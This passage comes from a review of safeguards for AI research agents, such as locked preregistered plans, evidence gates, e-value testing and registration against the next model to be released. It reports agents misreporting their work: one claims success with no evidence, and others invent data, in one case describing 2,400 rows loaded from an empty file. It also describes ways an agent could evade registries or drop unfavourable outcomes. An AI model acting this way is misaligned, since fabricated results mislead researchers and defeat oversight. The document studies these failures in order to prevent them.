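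The limits did stop the agent from turning a flawed claim into a supported one just by trying repeatedly. In a separate test, the researchers allowed ten rounds of ten candidates for each of the 150 flawed claims. The agent ran 10,716 candidates, and none passed.

The gates can also be added to an existing agent. When Wei and colleagues required NeuroClaw's claims to pass the Full standard as well, the share of flawed claims accepted fell from 23% to zero, and the agent kept every literature-supported claim it had accepted before.

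### Gates that check only for evidence

EviBound, an earlier system, also has gates before and after the experiment, but they check the more basic question of whether the agent finished the task. Before a run, the agent has to list the files, measurements and run record that will prove it did. Afterwards, the software looks for them in MLflow, a widely used tool for logging machine-learning experiments. This catches an agent that claims to have trained a model when the run crashed.

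Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested it on eight short tasks. An agent without gates claimed success on all eight and had verifiable evidence for none. With only the later gate, two of the eight tasks counted as false claims. With both gates, none did. Seven tasks passed, and the system blocked the eighth because its list contained placeholder values. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

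The test is too small to support the claim that EviBound eliminates false claims, since it covers one run of each task with one model. The comparison also favours EviBound. The agent without gates did not have to log its work, so a task could count as a false claim because it lacked a record. And in the two failures with a single gate, that gate blocked the claim, but only after the run had finished.

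EviBound also locks the plan much less strictly than CONFIRM does. If an agent promises that a model's error will fall below a certain value and the error turns out higher, EviBound sends the agent back to refine the contract that contains the promise. In another case, an agent promised eight measurements but its code produced only five, so EviBound let it remove the other three. That is reasonable for getting a task to run, but in a confirmatory experiment the agent could use the same procedure to drop an inconvenient outcome. CONFIRM locks the core of the question to prevent this.

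### POPPER: adding tests along the way

CONFIRM needs a complete plan before each analysis. POPPER, introduced in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), instead lets an agent invent new tests as it goes. It is designed to check broad hypotheses, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein). No single test can settle such a claim, and it is hard to list every useful test in advance.

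POPPER works in a loop:

1. One agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the hypothesis is true. It can see the names of the available tables and columns and the results of earlier tests, but not the data for the new one.
2. A language model judges whether the test is relevant to the hypothesis.
3. A second agent writes and runs the code, which produces a p-value.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
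5. If the product reaches a fixed threshold, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a set limit.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a bet. Suppose someone bets $1 that an effect exists and reinvests whatever they have after each round. If there is no effect, they should not expect to make money, and the chance that their $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20. So for an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

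Suppose the first test gives an e-value of 4. The second gives 0.5, which counts against the hypothesis and reduces the total to 2. The third gives 12, which raises the total to 24, above the threshold of 20, so the agent can stop and report support. If the third had given 8, the total would have been 16, and the agent could have run a fourth test without invalidating the error rate. Unlike in a group sequential design, the agent does not need to decide the number of tests in advance, because each additional test can lower the total as well as raise it.

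In exchange for this freedom, each test has to provide stronger evidence. POPPER converts p-values with the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where the user fixes κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5, the three e-values above correspond to p-values of about 1.6%, 100% and 0.17%. A researcher who had planned exactly three tests and used the simple correction from the sycophancy example would have needed only one p-value below 1.67%, so the first test would have been enough. POPPER needs a p-value of about 0.06% to reach 20 with a single test. CONFIRM uses ordinary p-values and counts the tests, which is often more efficient if the count is small and accurate.

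In the ZAP70 example, Huang and colleagues used an error rate of 10%, so the threshold was 10. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the total to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity correlated with that of related genes across body tissues, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits and raised the total to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

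### When the error guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main hypothesis is false, every smaller claim that the agent tests must be false too. Each p-value must be valid given what the agent already knows. And the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far. POPPER's code can enforce the third assumption, but the first two rely largely on the judgement of language models.

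The second ZAP70 test shows how the relevance assumption can fail. Tissues with many immune cells show high activity in many immune genes at once, so ZAP70 could correlate with genes related to interleukin-2 even if it did not regulate interleukin-2. POPPER's relevance check is supposed to remove such tests. To measure its effect, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that every hypothesis was false and counted how often POPPER accepted one at a nominal error rate of 10%. On the interleukin-2 benchmark, the false-positive rate was 8.2% with the check and 34% without it. But the check is imperfect. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, it rated about 85% as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

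Whether p-values are valid depends on the model's skill, and multiplying e-values cannot correct for an invalid test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER's false-positive rates were between 8.2% and 10.3% across three benchmarks. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark was 78%. Newer, more capable models still make statistical errors. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset, used an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery.

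Huang and colleagues also analysed 128 of POPPER's failures. The most common cause was a misinterpreted p-value (36%), and in 17% the agent had chosen a test that the hypothesis did not imply. They found no p-hacking. In one false positive, the agent meant to test whether variants near a gene affected immune traits linked to interleukin-2. It instead tested the gene's activity in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2, and treated the strong result as support.

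In a small comparison on 18 tasks, POPPER's error rate and power were similar to those of nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and it worked almost ten times faster. But it has so far run only on existing databases. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) praises POPPER for using agents to challenge claims, but notes that its experiments are statistical analyses, not physical interventions. Using existing data also weakens the assumption that the agent does not know the results. A language model may have read about the public databases during training, and shuffling the data would not reveal whether this had influenced its choice of tests.

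POPPER also limits the error rate only for each hypothesis separately, which is a problem when an agent checks many. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further corrections. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated an agent that repeatedly proposes a new model to replace its current best one. Each comparison used a valid e-value test, but without a correction across comparisons, the chance of at least one false replacement reached 99.9% after 500 candidates.

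Guo also tested whether it helps to freeze a candidate before looking at the evidence. When the simulated agent fixed its candidate first, a model with no real advantage passed 0.052% of the time. When the agent chose the best-looking of 64 variants and tested it on the same data, the rate was 3.8%, about 73 times higher. When it chose the variant the same way but tested it on fresh data, the rate fell to 0.063%.

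In the main simulation, the agent with the full set of safeguards had to show an improvement both on the development data and in a separate audit environment. It made no false replacements in 5,000 runs, but it adopted only about 20 to 25% of the models that were truly better in both.

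## Two studies whose software would not run unless the locked files matched

CONFIRM locks plans that an agent writes. In two other 2026 studies, researchers tested AI models at work and put similar locks on their own experiments, mainly to constrain themselves. Both studies ran into trouble partway through, so they show how a locked plan works when something goes wrong.

### Tests aimed at planted defects

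In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) asked whether a second AI model can improve the software tests that a first one writes. He used mutation testing, in which a tool plants small defects, called mutants, in working code and counts how many the tests catch. One model, the Tester, writes the first tests. The second, the Critic, then sees which mutants survived and writes more tests to catch them. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if two rounds in a row catch no new mutants.

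The experiment had three arms, all with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the Tester:

- **One-shot:** no Critic.
- **Same-company loop:** Claude Sonnet 5 is also the Critic.
- **Cross-company loop:** OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra is the Critic.

Each arm ran once on each of five Python modules, which makes 15 cells. Three modules came from Otterson's own public projects. For the other two, he went down the list of most-downloaded Python packages and took the first two that met criteria he had set in advance.

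His two hypotheses were that the same-company loop would catch more mutants than one-shot testing, and that the cross-company Critic would catch more of the surviving mutants than the same-company Critic. Each would count as supported only if the pooled test gave a p-value below 0.05 and the difference went in the predicted direction. He would report any other result as "not supported", and just as prominently.

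The test uses only mutants that one arm caught and the other missed. If the same arm caught all *n* of these, the p-value is 2 × 0.5^*n*. Five such mutants give 6.25%, which fails, and six give 3.1%, which passes.

### A lock that allowed recorded changes

Otterson, the only author, discloses that an AI assistant drafted the manuscript from his frozen records under his direction. He writes on his GitHub profile that he owns the design, evaluations and gates of his projects and directs Claude agents "to do the typing", so a model may also have typed parts of the protocol.

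The command that started the experiment first compared the protocol file with the latest version committed, or permanently saved, to the project's repository. If a single byte differed, no arm would run. Every run therefore followed a recorded plan, but not necessarily the original one, because Otterson could edit the file, commit the new version and carry on. He made ten numbered amendments to the protocol and one change to a prompt template, and recorded each in an add-only deviation log with its reason and cost.

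The lock could not protect the study from faulty measurement. The first analysis found 217 mutants that only the cross-company Critic had caught and none that only the same-company Critic had caught (p ≈ 10^−65). Nearly all of this difference was an artifact. The software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then rejected the incomplete replies and counted them as catching no mutants. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote much shorter replies and had no such limit. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found the problem by examining why those rounds had failed. Otterson points out that publishing the false result would not have violated any procedure.

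He raised the limit, made the software report any reply that reached it, and reran the affected cells:

| Hypothesis | Caught only by the predicted winner | Caught only by the other arm | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-company loop beats one-shot | 105 | 0 | 5 × 10^−32 | Supported |
| Cross-company Critic beats same-company | 5 | 0 | 6.25% | Not supported |

The first verdict has a problem too. Each arm generated its own starting tests, and these vary a lot. On one module, the same Tester caught anywhere from 50 to 168 mutants in repeated attempts. An arm could therefore win because it started with better tests, so the result does not isolate the Critic's contribution. Another AI model pointed this out when it reviewed the draft paper. The result met the locked criterion, but the locked design contained this flaw.

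### The cell that failed five times

The same-company loop never produced a usable result on the largest module, which had 255 of the study's 558 mutants. The token limit spoiled the original run, and a software deadlock froze the next three despite repeated fixes. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson committed a stopping rule to the deviation log, saying that he would record the result as missing if this attempt also failed. It failed, so both comparisons exclude that module.

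The rule may have determined whether the second hypothesis passed. The cross-company Critic had caught 254 of that module's 255 mutants. If the same-company Critic had finished, missed just one of those 254, and also missed the remaining mutant, the split would have been six to none and the hypothesis would have passed.

Otterson wrote the rule after four failures and before the fifth attempt, when 11 of the 15 cells already had valid results. It was therefore preregistered for the fifth attempt but was a disclosed deviation for the study as a whole. The protocol had allowed reruns of failed cells if he logged them, apparently without setting a limit.

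Rubin (2025) argues that preregistering a procedure that allows deviations does not let readers judge the severity of a test more transparently. This objection is serious when a researcher might change the plan in response to the data, but it has less force here because the rule depended only on whether the run finished, and a frozen run has no score that could influence the decision to keep or discard it. Still, Otterson already knew most of the other results when he chose to stop at five attempts rather than six.

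He avoided this in a second experiment, which fixed the starting tests so that both Critics worked from the same ones. He published the protocol before writing the program that would run it, and this time it included rules for failure:

- The software accepts or rejects a set of starting tests on mechanical checks alone, never on how many mutants it catches.
- It never reruns a cell that has a valid score.
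- It reruns a crashed cell once, then records it as missing.
- If it cannot reproduce the starting measurements, it discards all the arms that share that start and draws a replacement, up to a fixed number.

Otterson used each of the last two rules once, and neither event left a gap in the data. Across four modules with five repeats each, the same-company Critic caught an average of 78% of the mutants that the starting tests had missed. The cross-company Critic caught 17.8 percentage points more (interval 3.9 to 34.7). Otterson had specified in advance that this comparison was a pilot and would not produce a verdict.

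Even this result depends on how the plan counts failed replies. Claude's replies hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens three times. In one repeat, this left the same-company Critic with no kills, while the other Critic killed 39 of the 40 remaining mutants. The protocol counted such failures against the Critic because users would experience them too. Without that repeat, the gap shrinks to 12.9 points.

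### SlowLab's successive locks

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests how well AI agents run experiments that take months and cannot be undone. Each agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, and the agent can only let it grow or destroy it. At the end the agent recommends one set of climate settings, and a hidden program scores them by profit per square metre in weather the agent has never seen.

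The researchers wrote the plan, and their software ran the 480 campaigns. The agents decided what to plant and when. The study measured these decisions, so the lock did not cover them.

The software would not start unless the prompts, the model identities, the computing environment and the hashes of 167 files all matched the locked versions. Ding and Feng also committed in advance to the random seed that selected the 48 test sites. They published a hash of the seed with random characters mixed in, so that nobody could work out the seed by guessing. This stops the researchers from quietly redrawing the sites if they dislike the results, and keeps the sites hidden from future agents. But the seed is still secret, so outsiders cannot yet check that the sites came from it.

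The researchers locked the analysis code separately, while the campaigns were running and before any scores existed. The locks for a later set of reruns listed every file that had changed since the first lock.

SlowLab's first lock left out the preregistration documents, so the software would have run even if someone had rewritten them. Ding and Feng recorded the documents' hashes afterwards, using the versions in a commit they had pushed to the repository before the run. The omission probably did little harm, because that commit had already preserved the text. A bigger weakness is that no automated check compares the documents with the code. CONFIRM's code takes its instructions from the locked plan, whereas in SlowLab a person has to verify that the code does what the documents describe.

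### An error inside the lock

The locked code contained a mistake that affected the study's main baseline, a numerical optimiser that starts from a standard grower's settings and searches nearby. The optimiser's statistical model expected the climate settings in one order, but the software supplied them in alphabetical order. The same mistake affected a tool that predicted a growing crop's final profit, roughly doubling the error of its predictions halfway through the season. Earlier checks missed the mistake because they used a different path through the code.

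Ding and Feng found the error after the first part of the run. Under a new lock, they reran all 192 baseline campaigns on the same sites with the same seeds, chose the baseline's search range again by the same rule, and continued the 26 agent campaigns that had used the faulty tool from the point where they first received its output. They published both sets of results. The table shows how far each model's recommendations fell short of the baseline's, in euros per square metre:

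| Model | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.09 (p < 0.1%) | 5.60 (p < 0.1%) |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 2.05 (p = 4.4%) | 4.71 (p < 0.1%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1.43 (p = 29%) | 3.99 (p < 0.1%) |

The main finding is that these three low-cost models ended up near the standard grower's settings and well below the baseline. No method got a better result by reading measurements during the season.

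The correction looks sound, but the researchers already had the first results when they made it, and it strengthened their main finding. An error that made the baseline look better than it was might have been harder to notice. Publishing both versions at least lets readers see what changed.

An earlier change probably mattered more. The original plan named a plainer optimiser as the baseline. In a pilot on eight sites, it scored 7.30 euros below the grower's settings, which require no experiments. Ding and Feng replaced it before running any test site, and say they based the decision only on the comparison with the grower's settings, not on the language models' results. In the main study, the models ended within about 1.3 euros of those settings, so the original baseline might well have lost to the models. The choice of baseline could therefore have reversed the main result, though the pilot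 used different sites and nobody ran the old baseline on the test sites.

The researchers also exceeded the plan's limit of two retries for a failed campaign. One campaign needed more because the program that contacted the models did not recover from dropped connections. They recorded the decision to exceed the limit and kept all seven failed attempts.

These repairs were cheap because the greenhouses are simulated. The rerun cost $1.29 in model fees, whereas correcting a similar mistake in a real greenhouse would have taken another year.

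### When an agent cannot carry out the plan

Otterson, Ding and Feng could stop, find the fault and write an amendment, but an agent working alone might not do so. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 research tasks that an agent can finish only by doing something improper, so the only correct response is to admit failure. They gave the tasks to seven models in a simple agent setup, and human annotators labelled all 231 runs.

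The agent committed clear misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Adding runs with flawed methods but no misconduct brings the total to 34.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one case of misconduct, Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12, and the other five models fell in between.

Three of the tasks have little or no data. In one, the agent has to write a report on machine sensors, but the data file contains column headings and no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that do not exist.

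Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all three of these tasks, but their counts are lower. They ran each of the 21 combinations of model and task three times, and the agents finished the report with invented data in 36 of the 63 runs (57%). In 13 of the 63 runs (21%), the agents did not disclose that they had invented data.

The standard instructions explain part of this, because they told agents not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. When the researchers removed that wording, undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 runs to two, but agents still used invented data in 35 of the 63 runs. The 34.2% figure comes from runs that included that wording, so it may overstate the problem in ordinary use.

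The benchmark is also small, with three tasks for each kind of misconduct. The authors did the labelling themselves and did not measure how well the annotators agreed. The models are older than those in the studies by Otterson and by Ding and Feng.

None of the models tuned on test data or reported only the flattering metrics, which preregistration is meant to prevent. The worst results came from tasks with missing data or an unavailable required tool, and a locked plan could make failures on such tasks more likely. If the plan requires a particular dataset and the agent has no way to report that the dataset is empty, the lock puts the agent under the same pressure as an instruction never to stop.

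### What to write down about failure

The decision rule for the sycophancy study allowed for support, failure and no answer. It needs a fourth outcome, "not completed", because "no answer" means that the study ran and the evidence was inconclusive. The plan should also say what happens when something breaks, for example:

| What goes wrong | What the plan requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A training run crashes | Rerun it once with the same seed, then record it as missing | A script |
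| A reply reaches the length limit | Exclude that question for both models and report how often this happened | A script |
| More than one seed in ten is missing | Report "not completed" and give no verdict | A script |
| The question file is empty, or a company has withdrawn the model | Stop and report it, without a substitute | The agent stops, and a person decides whether to amend the plan |
| Somebody finds a bug after results exist | Lock a new version, rerun everything the bug affected and publish both sets of results | A person who has not seen the scores |

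The last row is stricter than either study. Otterson approved his own amendments, and Ding and Feng approved theirs, with results already available. But the amendments could be judged without the results, because anyone could see that the climate settings were in the wrong order, or that several replies ended at exactly 16,000 tokens. An agent could therefore request an amendment by describing the fault and listing the affected runs, but leaving out the scores. The approver would then not know which method the change would help.

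The agent also needs permission to stop. Yang and colleagues argue that training and evaluation should treat honest termination as a valid research outcome, but they warn against agents that give up too easily. A plan can reduce that risk by stating what the agent must try before stopping and requiring it to log each attempt.

Permission may not be enough, because agents often invented data even without pressure to finish. It would be safer to have a script check, before the agent starts, that every dataset has rows and every named model responds. The final analysis script could then accept only files whose hashes are in the plan, so the agent could not replace the data with its own.

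## Preregistering an analysis for the next model to be released

The locks in Otterson's study and in SlowLab could show that nobody had changed a plan without leaving a record, but not what somebody had run before recording the plan. If an agent had already tried all 36 paths in the sycophancy study and locked the one that passed, the registered run would probably give the same result, because the agent would be asking the same models the same questions.

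Statisticians who test their methods on simulated data also have this problem, since they can regenerate the data whenever they like. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies*, suggest taking the random seed from a future event such as a lottery draw, so that nobody can rehearse the registered run and anyone can check the seed afterwards. A lottery seed would stop an agent from picking lucky training runs for the sycophancy study, but it would do little about a prompt that pushes a model towards one answer, because the prompt has that effect whatever the seed.

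Thomas and colleagues propose waiting for a future event of another kind, the release of a new language model.

### The protocol and its template

Their protocol is for studies in which a language model does the measuring, for example by labelling texts whose labels then go into a statistical test. It works like this:

1. The researcher tries out prompts and settings on current models as freely as they like.
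2. They register the final procedure, with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. They wait until a company releases a model that qualifies.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

One of the three metrics in the sycophancy study is a second model's rating of open-ended replies, so the protocol could apply there. Thomas and colleagues provide a template that fits the AsPredicted form. Filled in for the rating model, it might look like this:

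| Field | What the researcher specifies | Sycophancy study |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No output exists from the model that will do the measuring | No, because the rating model is unreleased |
| Hypothesis | The effect, its direction and the rule for choosing the model | The new method lowers the share of sycophantic replies, as rated by the first general-purpose model that four named companies release after today |
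| Dependent variable | A formula over valid outputs | Replies rated sycophantic, divided by all replies with a valid rating |
| Conditions | Full prompt text, sampling settings, one item at a time or a batch | The rating prompt word for word, temperature 0, one reply at a time |
| Analyses | The tests and how to read them | The five-point decision rule |
| Exclusions | What makes an output invalid, and when to give up on a model | Retry once, then drop the reply; move to the next model if over half the ratings are invalid |
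| Sample size | The number of items and the dataset version | 500 replies from a named file |
| Other | Follow-up models, new model families, withdrawn models | Repeat on the two releases after that |

The rule for choosing the model is the hardest part to write. It has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies, even though companies keep adding and retiring product lines. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting checkable limits, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Their own registration covered "mid-tier" models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appear on OpenRouter, a single interface to many companies' models. "Mid-tier" is open to argument, since the models they later tested range from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8.

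The paper also recommends that AI research systems adopt the protocol, so that an agent commits to its procedure and a set of eligible models whenever it uses a language model in an analysis. CONFIRM's count of past tests is only as good as the log, but this protocol needs no record of what the agent tried beforehand, because the agent cannot run a model that has not been released. The exception is an agent or researcher inside the company that trains the next model, who may be able to use it before its release. The analysis script still needs an ordinary lock, because otherwise the agent could run the new model and then adjust the prompt to get a different answer.

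### Two tasks with nothing to find

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks they built so that any positive finding would be false. In the first, a model reads 100 peer reviews of machine-learning papers from 2020 and labels each as human or AI. The reviews predate widely available public language models, so they treat them all as human-written, and the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the second, a model reads 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judges which day had fewer calories. A dishonest researcher could claim that a diet programme took place between the two days, but there was none. The second day had fewer calories in 49 of the 100 pairs.

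They ran 20 models in 11 configurations. Some configurations changed the prompt, for instance by suggesting that polished wording points to AI, or that people make healthier substitutions on the second day. Others changed the sampling settings or gave the model ten items at once. They counted a combination of model and configuration as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

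The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that fail to recur when the same configuration runs on the next model released. If that model gives no usable output, the one after it counts instead. Here is the calculation for one configuration, which gave the plain review prompt ten reviews at a time, over six consecutive releases:

| Model | Reviews labelled AI | Hack? | On the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
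| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | Yes | Stopped |
| GPT 5.2 Chat | 0% | No | |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3% | Yes | Carried over |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | Yes | Carried over |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | Yes | Stopped |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | No | |

Two of the four hacks stopped, a mitigation rate of 50%. Across all models and configurations, the next model stopped 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (73.9%, interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 32 of 44 in the diet task (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

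A researcher who can search the newest model freely will usually find a hack that works, whereas a hack registered for the next model works about one time in four. In the review task, 12 of the 19 models that gave usable output were hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, as were 15 of 18 in the diet task.

The diet result is weaker evidence than it seems because the bar is so low. A model guessing at random would reach it, by picking the second day in at least 53 of 100 diaries, about 31% of the time. Of 184 usable combinations, 44 (24%) reached the bar, and 27% of these hacks recurred on the next model. Most of the hacks therefore look like noise, and they recurred about as often as noise would. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require the second day in 59% of diaries. Only two combinations got that far, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the same configurations gave 51%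 and 53% on the next model. Thomas and colleagues set the bar low so that a shift of about three points would be visible in a sample of 100.

In the review task, chance alone may not explain why hacks recurred, since 26% of them did but only 12% of usable combinations were hacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 13 human reviews as AI-written when it read them in batches and none when it read them one at a time. Batches had already caused smaller errors in three earlier models. A weakness that several companies' models share can also appear in the next model released.

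Thomas and colleagues simulated two researchers who look for such weaknesses. One registers whichever configuration gives the highest false rate on the latest model, and the other registers whichever has hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate was at least 60% in every case. When the researcher could register only one company's models, it was at least 50%, though some companies had very few hacks to count.

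### The run on Grok 4.20

The researchers then followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, failed on Grok 4.20.

With only seven hacks, six of them from the same 100 diaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The study also departed slightly from its plan, because GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. According to the paper, this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven hacks in the headline figure are GPT 5.4's. All five hacks from the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, failed on Grok 4.20, so the substitution did not make the protocol look better.

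The five eligible models that came out later served as exploratory follow-ups. Four of the six new models, including Grok 4.20, could still be hacked with at least one configuration. Thomas and colleagues use this result to answer the suggestion that researchers could wait for a newer model instead of preregistering. A newer model may be harder to hack on average, but a researcher who can search its configurations needs only one that works.

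A dishonest researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Registering all 11 would restore the free search and its 15 in 18 chance of success on the diet task. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo, but both safeguards date from when people filled in the forms. An agent could write dozens of plans that differ enough to be accepted.

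### Real effects, and the wait

A protocol that stopped every finding would have a perfect mitigation rate, so the researchers also checked whether theirs preserves real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% of pairs, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. They then compared how often an effect detected with one model was detected again with the next model and how often it was detected again with the same model. The intervals for the two rates overlapped at every effect strength. This is reassuring, but overlapping intervals cannot rule out a modest loss, and the test used the same lenient threshold of 53%. The review task did not allow a similar check.

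Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. The longest gap between eligible models was seven weeks, over the winter. Naming fewer companies lengthens the wait. A researcher who registered the day after Claude Opus 4.5 came out and named only Anthropic would have waited ten weeks for Claude Opus 4.6.

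A ten-day wait is short for a person writing a paper, but it is about a thousand times as long as each agent took in Miao and colleagues' experiment. An agent whose next step depends on the answer would have to stop or do something else. As with Registered Reports, it makes more sense to accept the wait only for the final test of an important claim.

### Where a new model does not help

Repeating an analysis with a new model can expose only the choices whose effect depended on the old one. Suppose the dishonest diet researcher had left the prompt alone and instead picked 100 people who happened to eat less on the second day. The effect would appear with every accurate model, including the next one. In the sycophancy study, an agent could choose the checkpoint and exclusions after seeing which ones favoured the new method. A new rating model would then be given the same favourable replies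 and would probably produce similar ratings. The protocol covers the choice of rater and its prompt, but baseline tuning, exclusions and the checkpoint need to be locked separately.

The next model may also give less usable or less consistent answers. Two of the 20 models gave no usable answers on the diet task in any configuration. Grok 4.20's share for the second day ranged from 45% to 58% across configurations, compared with 51% to 56% for GPT 5.4. A minimum quality check in the registration guards against the worst cases. The researcher has to specify the check and the data it uses in advance, because otherwise they could use it to discard a model whose results they dislike.

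### Wrong labels without any search

Preregistration guards against searching, but a labelling model can mislead a researcher who never searched. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. From these they built 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might test, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using several reasonable prompts for each task.

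If the two tests disagreed, they counted the model's conclusion as wrong. When the human labels showed no significant difference, the error was finding one. When the human labels did show a difference, the error was missing it or finding one in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of these two error rates. For GPT-4o, the most reliable model they tested, the first rate was 26.3% and the second was 36.0%, for an average of about 31%. For the smallest models, the average was about 50%.

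The result that matters most for preregistration is the 26.3% false-positive rate that Baumann and colleagues found. A researcher who registers one sensible prompt and one good model, and never looks at anything else, would expect 5%. The rate is higher because a model's mistakes can fall unevenly on the groups being compared. If a model tends to read blunt sentences as right-wing, and one party writes more bluntly, the labels will show a difference between the parties that doesn't exist. Waiting for the next model doesn't solve this, because that model will make uneven mistakes of its own.

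Some of these errors are minor. A conclusion counts as wrong if the p-value is 4% with one set of labels and 6% with the other, even though the human result is itself an estimate. The error rate was highest near the 5% threshold, where it approached 70%, but errors also occurred far from it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better, with diminishing returns.

Searching across models and prompts makes errors much more likely. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering all the models and prompts in advance and reporting every result.

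Their results also favour having people label some of the data. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave 30% or more. Statistical corrections that use the human labels to adjust for the model's mistakes lowered the rate to about the intended 5% but missed many more real effects. In the sycophancy study, a person could rate a random sample of replies, and the plan could require the new model's ratings to match the person's equally well for both methods before its verdict counts.

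### When the model is the subject

The protocol breaks down if the question is about one particular model. Someone who wants to know whether GPT 5.5 shows anchoring learns nothing from running the experiment on its successor. Vaccaro, in her position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is concerned with experiments of this kind, in which AI systems take the place of human participants. She lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results:

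| Stage | Choices |
|---|---|
| The agent | Model family, version, sampling settings, limits on tokens and time, fine-tuned or base model |
| Its surroundings | Memory, tools, system message, number of agents, timing and batching of requests |
| The prompt | Wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| The design | Tasks, scenarios, number of replies per condition |
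| Handling replies | Parsing, refusals, validity rules, retries |
| The analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of metrics, outliers |
| The report | Which results to include, whether to present exploration as planned, whether to mention pilots |

A minor setting, such as how to handle refusals, can decide a result. If a model declines to answer some questions, the researcher can drop those questions, ask again or count refusal as an answer, and each option may give a different average. Token limits matter too. If one condition allows longer answers, the agent may reason differently there for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

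Vaccaro's demonstration with anchoring also shows how a robustness check can mislead. The 2,430 versions came from nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and report that the effect generalises. This would be true of those three models and sound like careful work.

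In her template, a researcher names the exact model version and the date of access, because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. The researcher also includes the prompts word for word, the rules for handling refusals, and, if another model scores the replies, that model's version and prompt. Researchers who plan a robustness check report every variant they registered, and those who did pilot runs state whether the runs shaped the hypothesis.

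The template allows changes in stages, much as adaptive trials do. A researcher might write that if pilot accuracy is below 20%, they will lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a backup set. This would suit a research agent, which could follow such rules without asking anyone.

Vaccaro argues that published code lets others repeat the reported experiment but does not show which alternatives the author tried and dropped. She is replying to some machine-learning researchers who think publishing the code is enough because anyone can rerun a cheap experiment. She adds that researchers who combine published studies in systematic reviews can also redo their analyses at almost no cost, yet they now widely register their plans.

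The weak point of a preregistration is its statement that data collection has not begun, which nobody can check if the model is already released. Thomas and colleagues' protocol lets readers check that statement against the model's release date, but it works only for claims that a new model can test, such as a claim that language models in general show anchoring. The sycophancy study could be testing a claim of this kind. To test a claim that the new fine-tuning method works on models of a certain size, the agent could register the whole procedure and then train the next model of that size whose weights a company publishes.

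For a claim about one existing model, the questions have to be new instead of the model. A person could write them after the agent has locked its plan and keep them where the agent cannot read them until the final run. The agent may have done many practice runs on the model by then, but it will not have seen the model's answers to those questions.

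## Agents that search against a fixed score, in machine learning and alignment research

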